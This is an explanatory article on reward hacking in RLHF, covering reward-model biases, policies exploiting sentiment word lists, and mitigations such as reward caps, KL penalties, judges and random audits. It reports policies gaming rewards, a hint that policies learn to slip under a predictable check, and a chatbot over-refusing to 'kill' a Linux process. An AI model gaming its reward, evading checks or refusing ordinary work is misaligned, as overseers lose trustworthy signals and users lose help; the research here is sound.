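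Other scoring patterns were harder to justify. Most of the reward models scored common words higher than rare ones, and some still did so after Christian and colleagues accounted for sentiment. Terms for minority groups often scored very low whatever the question. Human raters on a ranking website ranked "Black people" about 200th of some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear mostly in rejected examples in the training data. If so, the models have learned to penalise the words themselves, much as a crude keyword filter would.

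Some of these preferences come from the language model on which the reward model is built. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Llama favour words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favour words about relationships. One developer used the same preference data to train a reward model on each. For the "greatest thing" question, the Llama version ranked "Freedom" first and the Gemma version ranked "Love" first, so checking the preference data alone would not reveal the cause.

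A learned scorer can also learn to reward a single cue by accident. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

Chatbots have shown similar behaviour. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user asks how to kill (stop) a Linux process. The chatbot refuses to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". Two paragraphs later, it recommends several tools for managing processes, including the command `kill`, so it could use the word in its technical sense even though it had first treated it as a threat.

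Lambert warns against blaming such refusals on reward training alone, because the choice of training data, the hidden instructions given to the chatbot and separate safety filters can all contribute. Researchers have since built tests for exaggerated safety behaviour, including XSTest. According to Lambert, these refusals have become less prominent as developers have narrowed the range of harms they train against. This is an observation about the industry rather than a measured rate, so it doesn't show how well current models handle figurative uses of "kill".

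### Finding the flaws

Word lists have an advantage over learned scorers because a developer can identify VADER's likely weaknesses from its lexicon and rules before training starts. The developer then only has to find out which of them a particular model will exploit.

Finding flaws in a neural scorer requires a search. Christian and colleagues could test every token individually because even the larger vocabularies have only about 256,000. Pairs of tokens number some 66 billion, so for longer answers they used a search that repeatedly swaps in tokens that seem likely to raise the score. Such a search can find flaws but can't show that none remain. One high-scoring answer to the question about the worst thing ever included the words "This famous response WINS!"

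A word list isn't a better reward than a learned scorer just because its mistakes are easier to find. They are easier to find partly because there are so many of them, and a model can still exploit a known mistake, such as the list's misreading of sarcasm.

### Caps and penalties

Capping or normalising the score reduces the payoff for repetition. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a smooth cap that compares a text's reward *r* with the reward of a reference text:

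$$r_{\text{capped}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

For a reward model trained on pairs, this is the probability that it would rank the new text above the reference. Suppose the summed VADER reward from the soup examples goes through this cap, with "It was great" as the reference. Going from five "great"s to sixteen would then multiply a text's odds by about 1.2, instead of about 840,000.

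The calculation takes almost no compute, and Marks and colleagues' runs collapsed without limits on the reward. But no cap or other rescaling can separate "It was great" from "Great, cold soup", because their original scores are equal.

A KL penalty discourages strings like "great great great" until the reward for them outweighs the penalty, but it does little against an ironic complaint, because that is ordinary English.

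Researchers disagree about how much the penalty helps, even with learned scorers. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, though they caution that other settings might change this. But Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. It is clearer that a strong enough penalty prevents the model from learning the task, as Yoon and colleagues found when they multiplied theirs by 50.

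Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, changed a reward model partway through training and varied the penalty. The policy's initial response was the same at every penalty, and its eventual response levelled off at about half of what the ideal formula implies. The shares calculated earlier for the soup examples are therefore probably too extreme for a real run, although the direction of the change may still be right.

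### Penalising shortcuts

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a forum post about a small experiment, changes the training algorithm instead of the reward. At each step, the algorithm estimates how much more reward the policy's most likely token brings than a typical token. If the difference is unusually large, training makes that token less likely. The reasoning is that a single word shouldn't transform the quality of a text, so a word that seems to is probably exploiting a flaw in the reward.

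The post tested this by rewarding GPT-2 for positive sentiment and giving it an even higher reward whenever it wrote "Nietzsche". Fifty models trained in the usual way used the name in 85% of their texts, compared with 26% for fifty models trained with the new method. Without the bonus, the two groups scored about the same for sentiment. Training with the new method took roughly 1.5 to 2.4 times as long.

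The new method may have delayed the exploit more than it prevented it, because these models also began to earn the bonus towards the end of training. The flaw was also easy to detect because one word was worth far more than any other. VADER spreads its rewards over thousands of words, so no single word such as "great" would stand out as much. A legitimate task can also depend on a single word, for example when the right answer to a question is "no".

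### Checking the meaning

*Word-sense disambiguation* means working out which dictionary sense a word has before looking up its value. With it, a scorer could avoid counting "great" in "a great deal of salt" as praise, and could tell copper the colour from copper the metal. It wouldn't help with "Great, cold soup", where "great" has its usual sense but the writer doesn't mean it. It also wouldn't fix VADER's treatment of "hardly".

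Scoring by word sense requires another program to choose each word's sense, and that program makes mistakes. In Rentoumi and colleagues' tests on ordinary headlines, a combined system that used word senses did worse when a program also had to supply the values for metaphorical senses. Under optimisation, a policy could also learn which neighbouring words make the sense-choosing program pick a favourable sense.

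A second scorer can measure something the first does not. Checks on fluency and topic catch the easier exploits but not irony or idiom, so the second scorer also has to assess whether the text expresses the intended attitude.

Pang and colleagues suggest another kind of second scorer, a network trained to tell the policy's texts from human ones. They expect it to catch obviously bad text but note that such networks are difficult to train. Combining several reward models can also have limited benefit. Wang, Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same errors, so a second model helps more if it comes from a different family.

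A *language-model judge* is a chatbot instructed to rate a text or choose between two. It can use the whole context, and a developer can ask it directly whether the writer is being sarcastic. On 444 pairs of answers, Wang, Du and colleagues' two main judges agreed with their stronger reward models about 85% and 86% of the time, while the two reward models agreed with each other on 91%. These figures measure agreement between models on answers that nobody had selected for irony, so they don't show how well a judge would detect a sarcastic "great".

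Using the judge as the reward would also make it a new optimisation target. One alternative is to use a better scorer only for occasional checks, as Wang, Du and colleagues did with their stronger reward models. During training, they gave randomly selected texts the stronger models' score instead of the usual one, and subtracted a penalty if the usual score had been much too high.

The expected fine stayed constant, so checking ten times as many texts meant fines a tenth as large. Going from checking 2% of texts to checking 20% raised the trained models' win rate with AI judges by about 4 percentage points, while rare, severe fines were barely better than no checks. Frequent checks take more computation, since the stronger models then score one text in five. When the checks targeted texts with suspiciously high scores, slightly more texts than expected fell just below the threshold, an early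 sign that policies can learn to avoid a predictable check.

### Before and after training

A developer can estimate what a change to the reward will do before paying for a training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the approximation

$$\Delta s\approx\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\Delta r),$$

where *f* is some feature of a text, Δ*s* is the change in how common it becomes and Δ*r* is the change in reward. The covariance measures whether texts with more of the feature gain more reward than other answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The constant κ depends on how long and how strongly the policy trains. The forecast correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent answer, mostly changes in formatting and in stock elements such as closing summaries. Forecasts of the effect on overall quality were less durable, and for the artificial changes to the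 reward, the early ranking had reversed after 200 steps.

A researcher could apply this to irony without a trained policy by sampling texts from the original model, having people mark the ironic ones, and calculating whether they score above the other continuations of the same prompt. In the soup examples, the covariance between irony and reward is about −0.0002 after "We ordered the soup," with the summed reward, and about +0.06 after the complaint about cold soup with full VADER. The signs match the changes in the earlier tables.

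The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to evaluate the final system with held-out human judgments, however high the reward. Because these judgments played no part in training, the policy has had no opportunity to exploit mistakes in them.

Reading a sample is slow, but the sample needn't be huge. If 5% of texts use a rewarded word ironically, 59 randomly chosen texts will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 texts, none of them ironic. Readers may disagree about what counts as ironic, so at least two people should mark each text without knowing which model wrote it.

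If the readers find a problem, developers can add their ratings to the scorer's training data and retrain it. Pang and colleagues consider this repeated labelling effective if there is enough money for good annotators and several rounds. The next check needs new texts, and preferably new readers, once the earlier ratings have shaped the reward.
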